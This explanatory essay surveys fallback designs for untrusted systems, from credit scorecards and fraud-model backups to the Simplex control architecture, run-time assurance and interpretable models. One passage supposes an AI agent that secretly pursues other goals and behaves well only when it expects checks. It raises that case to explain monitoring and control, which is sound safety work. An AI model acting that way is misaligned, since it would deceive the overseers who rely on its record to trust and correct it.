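# Falling Back to a Simpler Model When an AI System Loses Trust

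## What it means to fall back when trust is lost

Many automated systems have a capable component that normally does the job and a simpler one that takes over if the first goes wrong. Engineers call this handover falling back. Banks, aircraft makers, carmakers and AI companies all use some version of it. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) propose it for AI agents that place orders, route vehicles or balance power grids. They treat fallback as "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response", which means someone decides beforehand what to measure, which reading counts as out of control and what happens next.

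The pattern has four parts: a primary system that normally does the work and that nobody can fully verify, a monitor that watches it, a switch, and a fallback (or backup) that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. In consumer lending, for example, the primary might be a machine-learned model, a program fitted to the records of past loans that turns hundreds of facts about an applicant into an estimate of the risk of default. Its strength is that it can use relationships a human designer would struggle to find by hand. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) gives the example of a recent missed payment, which may be a much weaker sign of trouble on a card the customer rarely uses than on one in constant use. The fallback might be a scorecard, simple enough to work out with pencil and paper, that adds points for a long credit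 history, subtracts points for a missed payment, and approves applicants who score above a certain total.

The monitor checks inputs, outputs, internal signals or results for signs that the primary has become untrustworthy. FinRegLab reports that some banks track a "population stability index", which grows as current applicants diverge from the people in the model's training data on an input such as income. The lender sets a threshold for the index, say 0.25, and the switch sends applications to the scorecard once the index passes it. The monitor can raise a false alarm, which hands control to the backup when the primary is fine, or miss a real problem and leave the primary in control. The stability index can lead to both errors. A learned model may use thousands of inputs, and an alarm on each would keep going off over changes that hardly affect the predictions. And because the index measures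 one input at a time, it can miss a shift in how two inputs combine.

The banks in FinRegLab's account use simpler models in validation rather than in live decisions, as benchmarks to test whether the complex model's extra accuracy justifies its complexity. Canadian guidance comes closer to treating a simpler model as a fallback. OSFI, the country's bank regulator, will apply *Guideline E-23* from May 2027. The guideline lists contingency planning among the controls on model risk, and Mondaq's *Model risk governance for financial institutions* adds that lenders should keep a retired model as a benchmark or fallback. The scorecard in the example could therefore well be the primary model from the last decade.

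### Fallback and its neighbours

Several other responses to trouble resemble falling back. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, distinguishes fallback from two of them. A retry performs the failed action again, failover performs it on a different copy of the same component, and fallback uses a different mechanism to achieve the same result. Amazon itself almost never falls back, because it considers a rarely used mechanism likely to fail when needed. The table adds the other responses an operator might choose.

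| Response | What happens | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The system repeats the same step | The model's server times out, and the software sends the application again |
| Failover | An identical copy takes over | A second server running the same model scores the application |
| Fallback | A different mechanism does the job | The scorecard scores the application |
| Refusal | The system declines this request and keeps running | The software will not score an application with forged-looking papers |
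| Escalation | A person decides | A loan officer reads the file |
| Shutdown | The system stops for everyone | The lender closes online applications |
| Rollback | The operator withdraws a deployed model for all users and restores an earlier one | The lender pulls this year's model and reinstates last year's |

Failover switches to a copy of the same model, so it protects against a server failure but not against a flaw in the model. Rollback and fallback can both leave an older model doing the work, but a rollback removes the newer model from service. In a fallback, the primary model stays installed and may get the work back, sometimes as soon as the next application.

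People use these terms more loosely than the table does. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses "failover" and "fallback" interchangeably for replacing an unavailable language model with the next-best one from another provider. By Amazon's definitions this is fallback, since another company's model is a different mechanism. But if both mechanisms run all the time and share the live traffic, Amazon calls it failover. Some handovers between a simple and a complex model are not fallback either. For example, some banks run a "second look" arrangement, in which a traditional model decides first and a learned model reconsiders only the rejected applicants. This handover is not a response to lost trust in either model.

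An operator can also combine the responses. In the scheme of Dai and colleagues, a reading beyond a hard threshold narrows the system's range of actions, repeated breaches transfer control to a conservative policy, and a long period of high risk means a person must give approval before the system commits to anything.

### Four ways to lose trust

*Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the payments company Trustly scores transactions for fraud. Trustly's system falls back when data is missing or corrupt, or when the main model is down or slow, but not because of doubt about the model's judgement. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its AI models, a fallback follows only when a safety classifier (a smaller AI model that flags dangerous requests or outputs) has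 declined the request. Overloads and server errors go back to the developer instead. The two sets of triggers do not overlap, because "losing trust" means something different in each case.

A model can become unreliable even though nothing in it has broken, because its input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data it was trained and tested on. FinRegLab mentions a global pandemic as the kind of event in which credit models can deteriorate quickly. The lender then needs a backup that is more reliable on the unusual cases, regardless of how it performs on normal ones. A scorecard may meet this need, since a model with few inputs and coarse rules is less able to fit accidental patterns in the old data. But it may also fail, because drift affects traditional models too, and a scorecard built on loans from before the pandemic relies on the same outdated link between a good payment history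 and the next payment.

A component can also be faulty or compromised. The model's judgement might be sound, but its data may not arrive or its server may be down. The backup then has to be independent of whatever failed. Trustly draws data from nearly every bank in the United States, and any of them can go offline, so its engineers trained variants of the main model that each do without a particular group of inputs. If every model server is down, a small model built into the payment application takes over. Polleti and colleagues measured the resulting drop in a standard score for catching fraud without flagging honest payments. The largest drop was about 9% for the variants and 58% for the built-in model, which handles less than 0.00001% of the volume. The built-in model can survive the loss of the model servers but not of the application server. Tampering requires more independence than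 an outage does, because if an attacker has corrupted the training records, any backup trained on them is suspect as well.

When a user's request looks dangerous, the primary model may be working perfectly, and its skill is the problem. The backup should then be less capable in the relevant field, because an equally skilled model would be no improvement, even if it were fully independent of the primary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives this as the reason that flagged biology requests go from Fable 5 to a model that can give a malicious user less help.

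Finally, an operator may suspect that an AI agent is pursuing something other than its task, even when the situation is familiar, the hardware is working and the request is harmless. A good track record is less reassuring than usual in this case, because a model that behaved well only when it expected checks would have the same record. The operator therefore wants a better-understood backup, one whose behavior they can predict from more than its past performance. A weaker backup also helps somewhat, because it has fewer ways to carry out or hide a bad plan.

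An alarm rarely shows what caused it, so a single backup chosen in advance may not suit the problem that occurs. Suppose the lender's approvals double overnight. A new advertisement may have attracted applicants unlike those in the model's training data, a data feed may have started reporting incomes in cents instead of dollars, or a fraud ring may have worked out which answers lead to approval. The lender can rule out the model's own aims as a cause, because a credit model has none. The scorecard might cope with the new applicants. If it awards points for income, it would do no better than the learned model with the incomes in cents. It could do worse against the fraud ring, because a short list of rules is easier to game.

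### Four properties of a backup

"Simpler", "more conservative", "more interpretable" and "less capable" describe separate properties of a backup, though people often treat them as going together. A simpler mechanism has fewer inputs, parameters or steps. A conservative mechanism favours one kind of mistake over another. For example, a conservative lending rule turns away some good customers to avoid lending to bad ones. A mechanism is interpretable if a person can trace why it produced a given output. American lenders are legally required to have some interpretability, because they must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. A less capable mechanism does the task worse or cannot do parts of it at all.

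A system can be simple, transparent or conservative without being all three. A lender that raises its approval cutoff from a score of 700 to 750 makes its system more conservative, but the model stays just as complex. The rule "approve every applicant" is reckless, even though it is extremely simple and transparent. Some lenders restrict the structure of their learned models to make them "inherently interpretable", but FinRegLab notes that these models can still involve complex mathematics that needs careful validation. Whether a change is conservative also depends on whose losses count, because a higher cutoff protects the lender but denies loans to some people who would have repaid.

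Even a very weak model can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small neural networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is good evidence of this. One of the networks reads ten numbers and picks out the position of the second largest, which a few lines of ordinary code can do without error. The network has 432 parameters, compared with billions in a large language model, and is right 95.3% of the time. In January 2026, ARC reported that its researchers had failed to fully understand this network despite substantial effort. The largest network they more or less understood has 32 parameters and handles three numbers.

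ARC sets a high standard for understanding a network, which is to estimate its accuracy by reasoning about its structure, without running it on examples. For a network with ten parameters, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. For a 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 internal units roughly compute, and said that just matching the precision of random testing with the same amount of computing would be a major breakthrough. An operator choosing a backup could reasonably accept a lower standard.

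The researchers also built a network for the same task by hand. It has 22 internal units, more than the trained one, and reaches 99% accuracy. People understand this larger, more capable network because they designed it. That suggests the trained network is hard to understand more because of how it got its parameters than because of its size. An operator who replaces a distrusted large learned model with a small learned one loses capability and may not understand the new model any better. The swap could still be sensible, but only if the small model can do less damage.

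### When switching is the safer choice

For any such system, whether switching to the backup is safer than keeping the primary or stopping depends on how each option performs in the circumstances that set off the alarm. The backup's everyday record is not enough to decide this. The lender in the example already knows that the scorecard is worse on an average day; otherwise it would use the scorecard all the time.

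To illustrate, suppose a slump has set off the lender's monitor and such alarms are correct half the time. The table uses invented figures to show the expected loss per application in dollars, counting lost business as the cost of stopping.

| Option | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the learned model | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Switch to a scorecard that the slump does not affect | 30 | 30 | 30 |
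| Switch to a scorecard that the slump also damages | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Stop lending | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the scorecard remains reliable in the slump, switching to it is clearly best. If the slump makes the scorecard less reliable too, switching is still better than keeping the learned model, but the lender would do better to stop. The lender can't tell which case applies from the scorecard's simplicity. It would need evidence of how the scorecard performs in slumps, which are rare.

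The consequences of stopping vary a great deal by field. A lender can close for an afternoon. A person chatting with an AI model can usually wait too, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how users can turn off automatic switching so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. An aircraft cannot pause in mid-flight, so its backup only needs to work better than the failing primary system.

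## The Simplex architecture and its verified backup controller

Control engineers, who write the software that flies aircraft and runs factory equipment, can often judge better than the lender when a backup will work. They have equations for how the machine moves, so they can work out beforehand which situations a backup controller can handle, and switch to it while the machine is still in one of them. The Simplex architecture does this with an unverified controller that normally runs the machine, a verified backup controller, and a decision module that watches the machine and switches between the two.

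Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s to make software upgrades less risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a better process because the last change to its control code had stopped production. The usual protection was to run the same program on several computers and act on the majority's output, which works badly for upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. Under Simplex, the new code could run the plant while a trusted controller stood by. The team demonstrated this with a computer balancing an upright pendulum. They invited audiences to put any bugs they liked into the control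 software, and performance could improve but not get worse. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes how engineers have more recently put the same design around deep-learning components.

### Sha's argument for a simple backup

Sha made the general case in a 2001 *IEEE Software* article. It starts from three postulates, which the University of Illinois course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* list as "Complexity breeds bugs", "All bugs are not equal" and "All budgets are finite". The second means that programmers find the obvious bugs quickly and the last few only with great effort, if ever. The third means that a team writing several versions of a program has less time for each. Complexity here is the number of cases someone would have to check to be sure the program is right, so a very slow program can still be simple.

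A formula that fits the first two postulates is R = exp(−C/E), where R is the probability that the software completes a mission without failing, C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. (The full version multiplies C by the length of the mission and a constant, both set to 1 here.) Foo, in a slide summary of *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, presents it as a simple model that satisfies the postulates. It is not a fit to real failure data. It is useful for comparing ways to spend a fixed budget of effort, as the table does for a task of complexity 1, a budget of 10 and a simple version of complexity 0.1.

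| How the team spends its effort | Reliability | Failures per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| One complex version | 0.905 | 95 |
| Three complex versions, majority vote | 0.833 | 167 |
| Two complex versions, perfect test | 0.967 | 33 |
| One complex and one simple version, perfect test | 0.996 | 4 |
| One simple version | 0.990 | 10 |

With three versions, each gets an effort of 3.33 and has a reliability r of exp(−0.3), or 0.741. The majority is right if at least two versions work, which has probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), or 0.833. So voting is less reliable than putting all the effort into one version, even though the calculation favors voting by assuming that the versions fail independently.

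In the arrangement Sha favours, the complex version and the simple one each get an effort of 5, which gives them reliabilities of 0.819 and 0.980. A test checks the complex version's result, and the simple version takes over if the result is wrong. The system then fails only if both versions fail, which has a probability of 0.181 × 0.020, or about 0.004.

Much of this gain comes from the perfect test. Without a test, the team would rely on a complex version built with half the budget, and reliability would be 0.819. A test that caught half of the complex version's failures would raise reliability to 0.908, hardly better than the single version. The assumption that the two versions fail independently matters less. In the worst case, the simple version would fail only on missions where the complex one had also failed, and reliability would be 0.980, or 20 failures per 1,000 missions instead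 of 4. According to Foo, Sha regarded both assumptions as hard to meet in practice.

The last row of the table shows that a team that cared only about reliability could devote all its resources to the simple version and reach 0.990, which is close to the best figure and better than the combination's worst case. A team would add the complex version because it performs better when it works.

The model favors a single version over voting only up to a point. Lee Pike's *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports Sha's conclusion that one well-funded version almost always beats three that vote. In the formula, however, voting becomes more reliable once effort exceeds about 22 times complexity, where a single version is about 96% reliable. Makers of flight software presumably work far beyond that point, so for them the better objection to voting is that separately written versions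 tend to share faults, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in a 1986 experiment.

### Checking a sort and checking a controller

Sha's standard example is a sorting program. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, is easy to write and verify but slow. Quick sort is much faster but easier to get wrong. For a million items, bubble sort needs up to about 500 billion comparisons, while quick sort typically needs a few tens of millions. In the Illinois course, a student named Joe has to write a sorting program and has only a 50% chance of getting quick sort right. A fast, correct program earns an A, a slow, correct one earns a B, and an incorrect one earns an F. Joe can rule out the F by writing both sorts. His program runs quick sort, checks the result, and runs bubble sort on the original list if the check fails.

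The check takes little computation because the program goes through the list only once, comparing each item with the next, for a total of about a million comparisons. It is incomplete, however, because a faulty quick sort could drop or alter some items and still return a list in order, as Pike points out. Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes a design that prevents such errors. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified component that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. A timer handles the case where the fast program never finishes. The output is then correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting.

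The backup in this example fully meets the critical requirement, a correct order, and gives up only the desirable one, speed. Many machines allow a similar division. The Illinois course gives power steering as an example. Power assistance makes steering easier, but the driver must be able to steer even if the power fails, and a mechanical linkage is enough for that.

Unlike a sorting program's output, a controller's command may be impossible to check for correctness. If a flight controller moves the elevator by three degrees, no quick check can establish that three was the right number. Comparing it with the backup's command would not help either, because Sha and colleagues designed Simplex for controllers that are allowed to disagree. The primary and the backup can both keep an aircraft safe while issuing different commands, and there would be no reason to have a primary that had to match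 the backup.

In Sha's solution, the decision module predicts the state a command would put the machine in and checks whether the backup could still take over safely from there. If the backup might not be able to, the module rejects the command. Otherwise it gives the primary "the benefit of doubt" and allows the command, even if it is odd or wasteful. This test is less strict than the one for sorting. It keeps the machine out of danger but does not make it do its job well, so a primary that only flew in circles would pass.

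### When the decision module has to switch

Engineers write down the limits that the machine must stay within, such as a maximum engine speed or a minimum distance from an obstacle. States within all the limits are called admissible. Switching to the backup controller at the edge of the admissible states is too late, because the machine's inertia can carry it past the limit. Foo's summary compares this to trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall.

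Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 m/s. Its backup controller only brakes, at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 s to respond. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before it starts to slow and 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m while slowing down, so the backup must take over at least 50 m from the obstacle. At 49 m the car is still in an admissible state, since it has hit nothing, but switching to the backup can no longer prevent a collision. The required distance depends on speed, and is 15 m at 10 m/s and 105 m at 30 m/s. The recovery region is the set of all combinations of speed and distance from which the backup can stop the car in time.

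The decision module must also allow for the time between checks. If it checks every 0.1 s and the primary might accelerate at 3 m/s² in between, the car could be 2 m closer and moving at 20.3 m/s by the next check. It would then need 51.4 m to stop, so the module must switch if the car is within about 53.4 m now. Damare, Roy and colleagues state the general rule in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. The module switches if the proposed command could put the system in an unsafe state during the next control period, or leave it outside the recovery region at the end of that period.

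The safety proof starts with the system inside the recovery region. At each check, either the primary's command is certain to keep it there or the backup takes over while the system is still inside. The same argument applies at every later check, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Damare and colleagues applied the rule to a neural network controlling the voltage of a small power grid, and the grid stayed safe even when they fed the network inputs designed to make it fail. They use a heuristic to decide when to hand control back to the primary, since the safety proof does not depend on that decision.

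The car's recovery region follows from school physics, but an aircraft has many interacting quantities, so engineers need a more general way to find the region. One method uses a Lyapunov function, which works somewhat like energy. A marble rolling in a bowl with friction keeps losing energy, so if it starts with too little to reach the lowest point of the rim, it stays in the bowl. A Lyapunov function assigns a comparable number to every state of a machine under the backup's control, and states with the same number form a contour. If the number always falls, a machine that starts inside a contour stays inside it. The engineer looks for the largest contour that fits inside the admissible states and uses it as the switching boundary.

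Suppose, for example, that a vehicle is off its intended path by x and drifting at speed v, and the backup steers so that v changes at the rate −x − v, like a spring with a damper. The vehicle must stay within 1 unit of the path. With this backup, the function V = 1.5x² + xv + v² changes at the rate −(x² + v²), which is negative unless the vehicle is at rest on the path. The largest contour of V that stays within the limit is the ellipse V = 1.25. At x = 0.5, v = 0.5, V is 0.875, so the primary may stay in control. The state x = 0.8, v = 0.8 is also within the limit, but V is 2.24, so the module would already have switched to the backup. Solving the equations confirms that the earlier switch was necessary, because from this state the backup would let the vehicle drift out to 1.02.

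With more than two quantities, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure for finding it. Engineers approximate the machine with linear equations and express its limits as linear constraints. An optimisation program then returns the backup's control rule and a matrix P, and the recovery region is the set of states x for which xᵀPx is less than 1. Engineers have used the method for systems as complicated as automated landing manoeuvres for an F-16 fighter.

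The ellipsoid is usually smaller than the true recovery region, but the module can rely only on states from which someone has proved the backup can recover. In the example above, the state x = 0.8, v = 0.5 has V = 1.61, which is outside the ellipse, so the module would take control from the primary unnecessarily, even though the vehicle would drift no further than 0.91. Foo's summary treats this as a minor problem, because engineers tune a backup for the widest possible range of stable states and the primary's own range is generally narrower. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, treat it as the main practical weakness of Simplex.

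Recomputing the recovery region at every step would leave less of it unused, but an onboard computer might miss its deadline, so Jäger and colleagues do most of the computation in advance. Their test vehicle is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They calculated separate recovery regions for gentle and sharp bends and for two versions of the backup. During driving, the module looks up the regions for the bend ahead and lets the primary continue as long as either backup could recover. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is under a tenth of the control period. It kept a primary trained by imitation within bounds.

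### The Boeing 777

Sha's main example from practice is the Boeing 777's flight control system. It protects against hardware faults with three parallel channels, each with three different makes of processor, and against faults in the control software with two controllers. The normal controller, developed for the 777, is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. Sha's principle is that the 777 under its normal controller "should fly within the stability envelope of its secondary controller".

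Sha calls the control laws of a 747 simple because they have little residual complexity, meaning that few cases still need checking. Even an intricate program has none left once someone has formally verified it, and decades of use reduce it too. By the same reasoning, the lender's retired scorecard would be a better fallback than a small model trained last week. But a track record is weaker evidence than a proof, because it covers only the conditions 747s have flown in. The 777 is a different aircraft, so engineers have to show that the old laws suit it.

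### Black-Box Simplex

A verified backup is often hard to build, and engineers have no direct method for building one if a system's equations or limits are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need one. The backup can be a neural network or any other program, and may even be wrong, because the decision module checks each of its plans before relying on it.

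At every step, the primary proposes one command. The backup then proposes a series of commands to follow it, ending in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a car stopped at the roadside or aircraft flying in circles that do not cross. Together these form a plan, which the decision module simulates. If the system stays safe throughout the plan and afterwards, the module stores the plan and carries out the primary's command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the last plan that passed. The system therefore always has a checked plan in reserve, provided it had one at the start and the module's checks are correct.

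A module that rejected every proposal would be safe but not useful, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the primary keeps control throughout if a safe continuation exists for each of its commands, the backup always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan. A poor backup therefore reduces performance without making the system unsafe.

The researchers tested the design in simulation. Twelve robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side, keeping more than 1.7 units apart. The researchers deliberately weakened the controllers by cutting short their calculations. The module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived without any two coming closer than 1.724 units.

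The other tests used a detailed model of the F-16. The primary controller flew every aircraft towards the centre of a circle, where they would collide. The researchers used neural networks as the backup. These networks compress a collision-avoidance system meant for encounters between two aircraft, but the tests applied them to larger groups. The table compares the networks acting alone with the same networks under Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. A separation of less than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

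| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe. The smaller distance is the better result because the networks alone sent the aircraft on long detours, while Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the limit required. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

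The half-foot margin is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. The aircraft tests assumed that the model predicted every movement exactly. A real gust of wind would use up the margin at once, though the planes would still be far from a near miss. The module can allow for uncertainty by calculating all the states that the system might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear motion. Mehmood and colleagues describe that kind of calculation as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems such as the fifteen aircraft, which have 240 changing quantities.

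Even plain simulation takes time. The researchers' simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, simulating fifteen aircraft one after another in the two seconds between decisions would cover only about seven seconds of flight, and flying across the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code or parallel processors would help. If the check still did not finish in time, the system would remain safe but would spend much of its time following old plans.

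### What the guarantee depends on

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought, which share most of their premises. One verifies the backup controller heavily, and the other assumes nothing about it. According to the paper, both can give formal guarantees.

1. The limits are complete. Every outcome that the operator needs to avoid lies outside the admissible states.
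2. The decision module knows the current state, because the sensors report everything relevant and report it accurately.
3. The model of the system is accurate enough to predict the effect of any command, including the effect of disturbances.
4. From every state in the recovery region, the backup keeps the system within its limits. In Black-Box Simplex, the stored plan has to do this from the current state only.
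5. The system starts inside the recovery region, or with a safe plan already stored.
6. The decision module is correct and never passes a command that could take the system beyond recovery before the next check.
7. The module and the backup finish on time in every control period.
8. Faults in the primary cannot corrupt or block the module or the backup.
9. The backup's commands take effect, so the brakes or control surfaces must work.

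None of these premises requires the primary to be competent or well-intentioned, so the design appeals to people who want to use components they cannot verify. The premises also do not require independent faults, which the figure of 0.996 depended on. Sha's formula treats the backup as a program that sometimes fails, while the Simplex proof assumes it does not fail within its region. A shared cause of failure can still make the other premises false, for example if one bad sensor misleads both controllers and the module.

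The third premise is demanding, and it is unclear what would replace it for a language-model agent, since nobody can write down the agent's surroundings as equations. The premise can fail even for the car. On a wet road that halves its braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 m to stop. If the module still switches at 50 m, it will follow its rule correctly, but the car will hit the obstacle at 14 m/s. Where engineers have no precise model, as in some chemical plants, they may have to find the recovery region by experiment. Jäger and colleagues had a good model of their robot, but still used a more detailed simulation to decide how far ahead the module should look, because the equations left out some effects.

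Engineers have more control over the seventh and eighth premises. The original Simplex design protected only against faults in the primary controller, so a crash of the shared operating system could also stop the backup. Abdi and colleagues address this partly by running the backup first in each period and placing its command in the queue for the motors. The primary runs next, and its command replaces the backup's only if the decision module approves. If the primary hangs, the safe command is already in the queue. If the backup takes longer than it ever should in normal operation, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer from read-only memory, early enough for the backup to run again before its deadline. This handles faults that stop the backup from sending a command, but Abdi and colleagues assume that no fault makes it send a wrong one.

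## What makes a backup model worth trusting

The Simplex proof depends on the backup working everywhere in its recovery region. Outside control engineering, few operators can prove this about their backup, so they are left with the rougher argument that it is safer because it is simpler. That argument holds only if the backup has fewer faults than the primary, people can find the faults it does have, it can handle the cases that set off the alarm, and it does not tend to fail when the primary fails.

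Simpler hand-written software can reasonably be expected to have fewer faults, and Sha's reliability model assumes this. But a learned model can also pick up faults from its training data, and a simpler model trained on the same data may pick up the same ones. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to recognise people who had had a heart attack from their answers to an American health survey. The models ranged from logistic regression, a weighted sum like a scorecard, to large pretrained networks. All ten scored about 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not.

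Two of the 39 inputs, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often come after the heart attack, so they are little help in screening undiagnosed people. When the researchers removed them, logistic regression's score fell from 0.891 to 0.841, and the best pretrained network's fell from 0.893 to 0.844. The fault was in the data, and it had raised the simple model's score about as much as the network's.

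### Four grounds for trust

An operator can look for a formal proof, a long service record, human inspection, or limits on the harm a backup can do, rather than relying on its simplicity alone.

A proof about a backup model may not establish what the operator needs to know. For example, CORELS, a program that builds short lists of if-then rules, proves that no other list it could have chosen strikes a better balance between accuracy and length on the training data. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, extend this guarantee to systems that combine a rule list with an opaque model. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the training data and does not show that the rules will be right about new cases. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, likewise warn that, for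 models of physical machines, engineers with a proven bound for one component still have to check the switching, the numerical accuracy and the integration with the rest of the system.

A long service record, like that of the 747 control laws in the Boeing 777, covers only the conditions a system has met. The software that tracked the motion of the Ariane 5 rocket had a good record on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 had. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed grew too large for its 16-bit format, whose maximum is 32,767. The unit running the software stopped sending valid data, and the rocket swerved and broke up. The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but engineers had left it running because Ariane 4 needed it.

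Inspecting a model can reveal why it makes a mistake, but people may still need a test to notice the mistake. In the heart study, the most readable of the more flexible models was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve for each input and extra terms for some pairs of inputs. At the threshold chosen for screening, it found 89.0% of the men who had had heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women. The researchers could see that sex affected the result through its interactions with age, general health and smoking. They cut the gap to about one percentage point by editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex. But they had discovered the gap by counting missed cases, which works for any model. XGBoost, which is much less readable, had the same gap, and separate thresholds for men and women closed it about as well.

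A backup that does almost nothing can be acceptable if the harm it can do is limited. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a system in which two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their results differed. Red lights keep trains apart whatever has gone wrong in the programs, but they also stop service, and they do not come on if both programs make the same mistake. Restricting a backup's access limits harm more than reducing its skill does, because a less capable language model that inherits the primary's passwords can still delete the same files.

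### Readable models and the accuracy objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for relying on inspection. In a 2019 article, she argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models rather than try to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation produced separately from a model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. One of her examples is a list of three rules, built with the CORELS algorithm, that predicts from age, sex and past offences whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. Rudin expects many problems to have simple, accurate models, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

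Rudin called the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables in which each column already means something, such as age or income. The heart study supports her. Without the two misleading inputs, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.843, and the other nine models scored between 0.8395 and 0.844. It also rated 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate model took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. That difference would matter in a backup that has to take over at once. But this survey may be an easy case for readable models, because even logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best score, which left little room for a complex model to do better.

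A broader test gives a slightly less favourable result. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested their own readable model on 300 datasets. Like the explainable boosting machine, it adds up curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs of inputs. It was competitive, ranking 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories.

The kind of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines did best, closely followed by a method that searches for short formulas. Linear models, which include scorecards, were near the bottom. For yes-or-no predictions, most methods performed about equally well. A lender might therefore lose little accuracy by using a scorecard to predict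 whether a borrower will default, but lose more by using one to predict how much money a default will cost.

These comparisons all use tabular data. Rudin's argument is much harder to apply to conversation or code, where a single word or symbol means little on its own. Nobody has a readable model that can do the work of a large language model, and ARC's trouble with a network of 432 parameters suggests that shrinking the language model would not produce one.

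### Easy cases and unfamiliar cases

An organisation can also use a hybrid model, in which a gate sends some cases to a readable model and the rest to an opaque one. Ferry and colleagues use a small example to explain why this might improve accuracy as well as readability. In the example, a model has to colour each square in a grid of 36 black or white. If it chooses each colour separately, there are 2³⁶ possible patterns. If the 16 squares in the middle form four single-colour blocks in the correct pattern, a simple model can colour them with four choices. That leaves 20 squares for the complex model and 2²⁴ possible patterns in total. With 4,096 times fewer patterns available, the system is less likely to settle on a wrong one that happens to fit the training data.

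In their experiments, the hybrids matched and sometimes beat the opaque model's accuracy while giving readable decisions in some cases. But according to *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026), existing hybrids often keep the opaque model's accuracy only by sending it the vast majority of cases, which leaves only a small share with readable decisions.

These results are weak evidence for using a readable model as a backup, because the readable model in a hybrid handles cases where a simple rule is good enough, while a backup has to handle cases that were too strange for the primary model.

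To test their readable model on unfamiliar data, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a region from the interior of each dataset, trained on the rest and tested on the missing part. They used a search algorithm to find regions that were hard to predict. On 22 datasets, they compared the model with LightGBM, one of the strongest opaque methods, using R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The readable model's score fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22. The average advantage was 0.247, but two datasets account for most of that, and the median was about 0.12.

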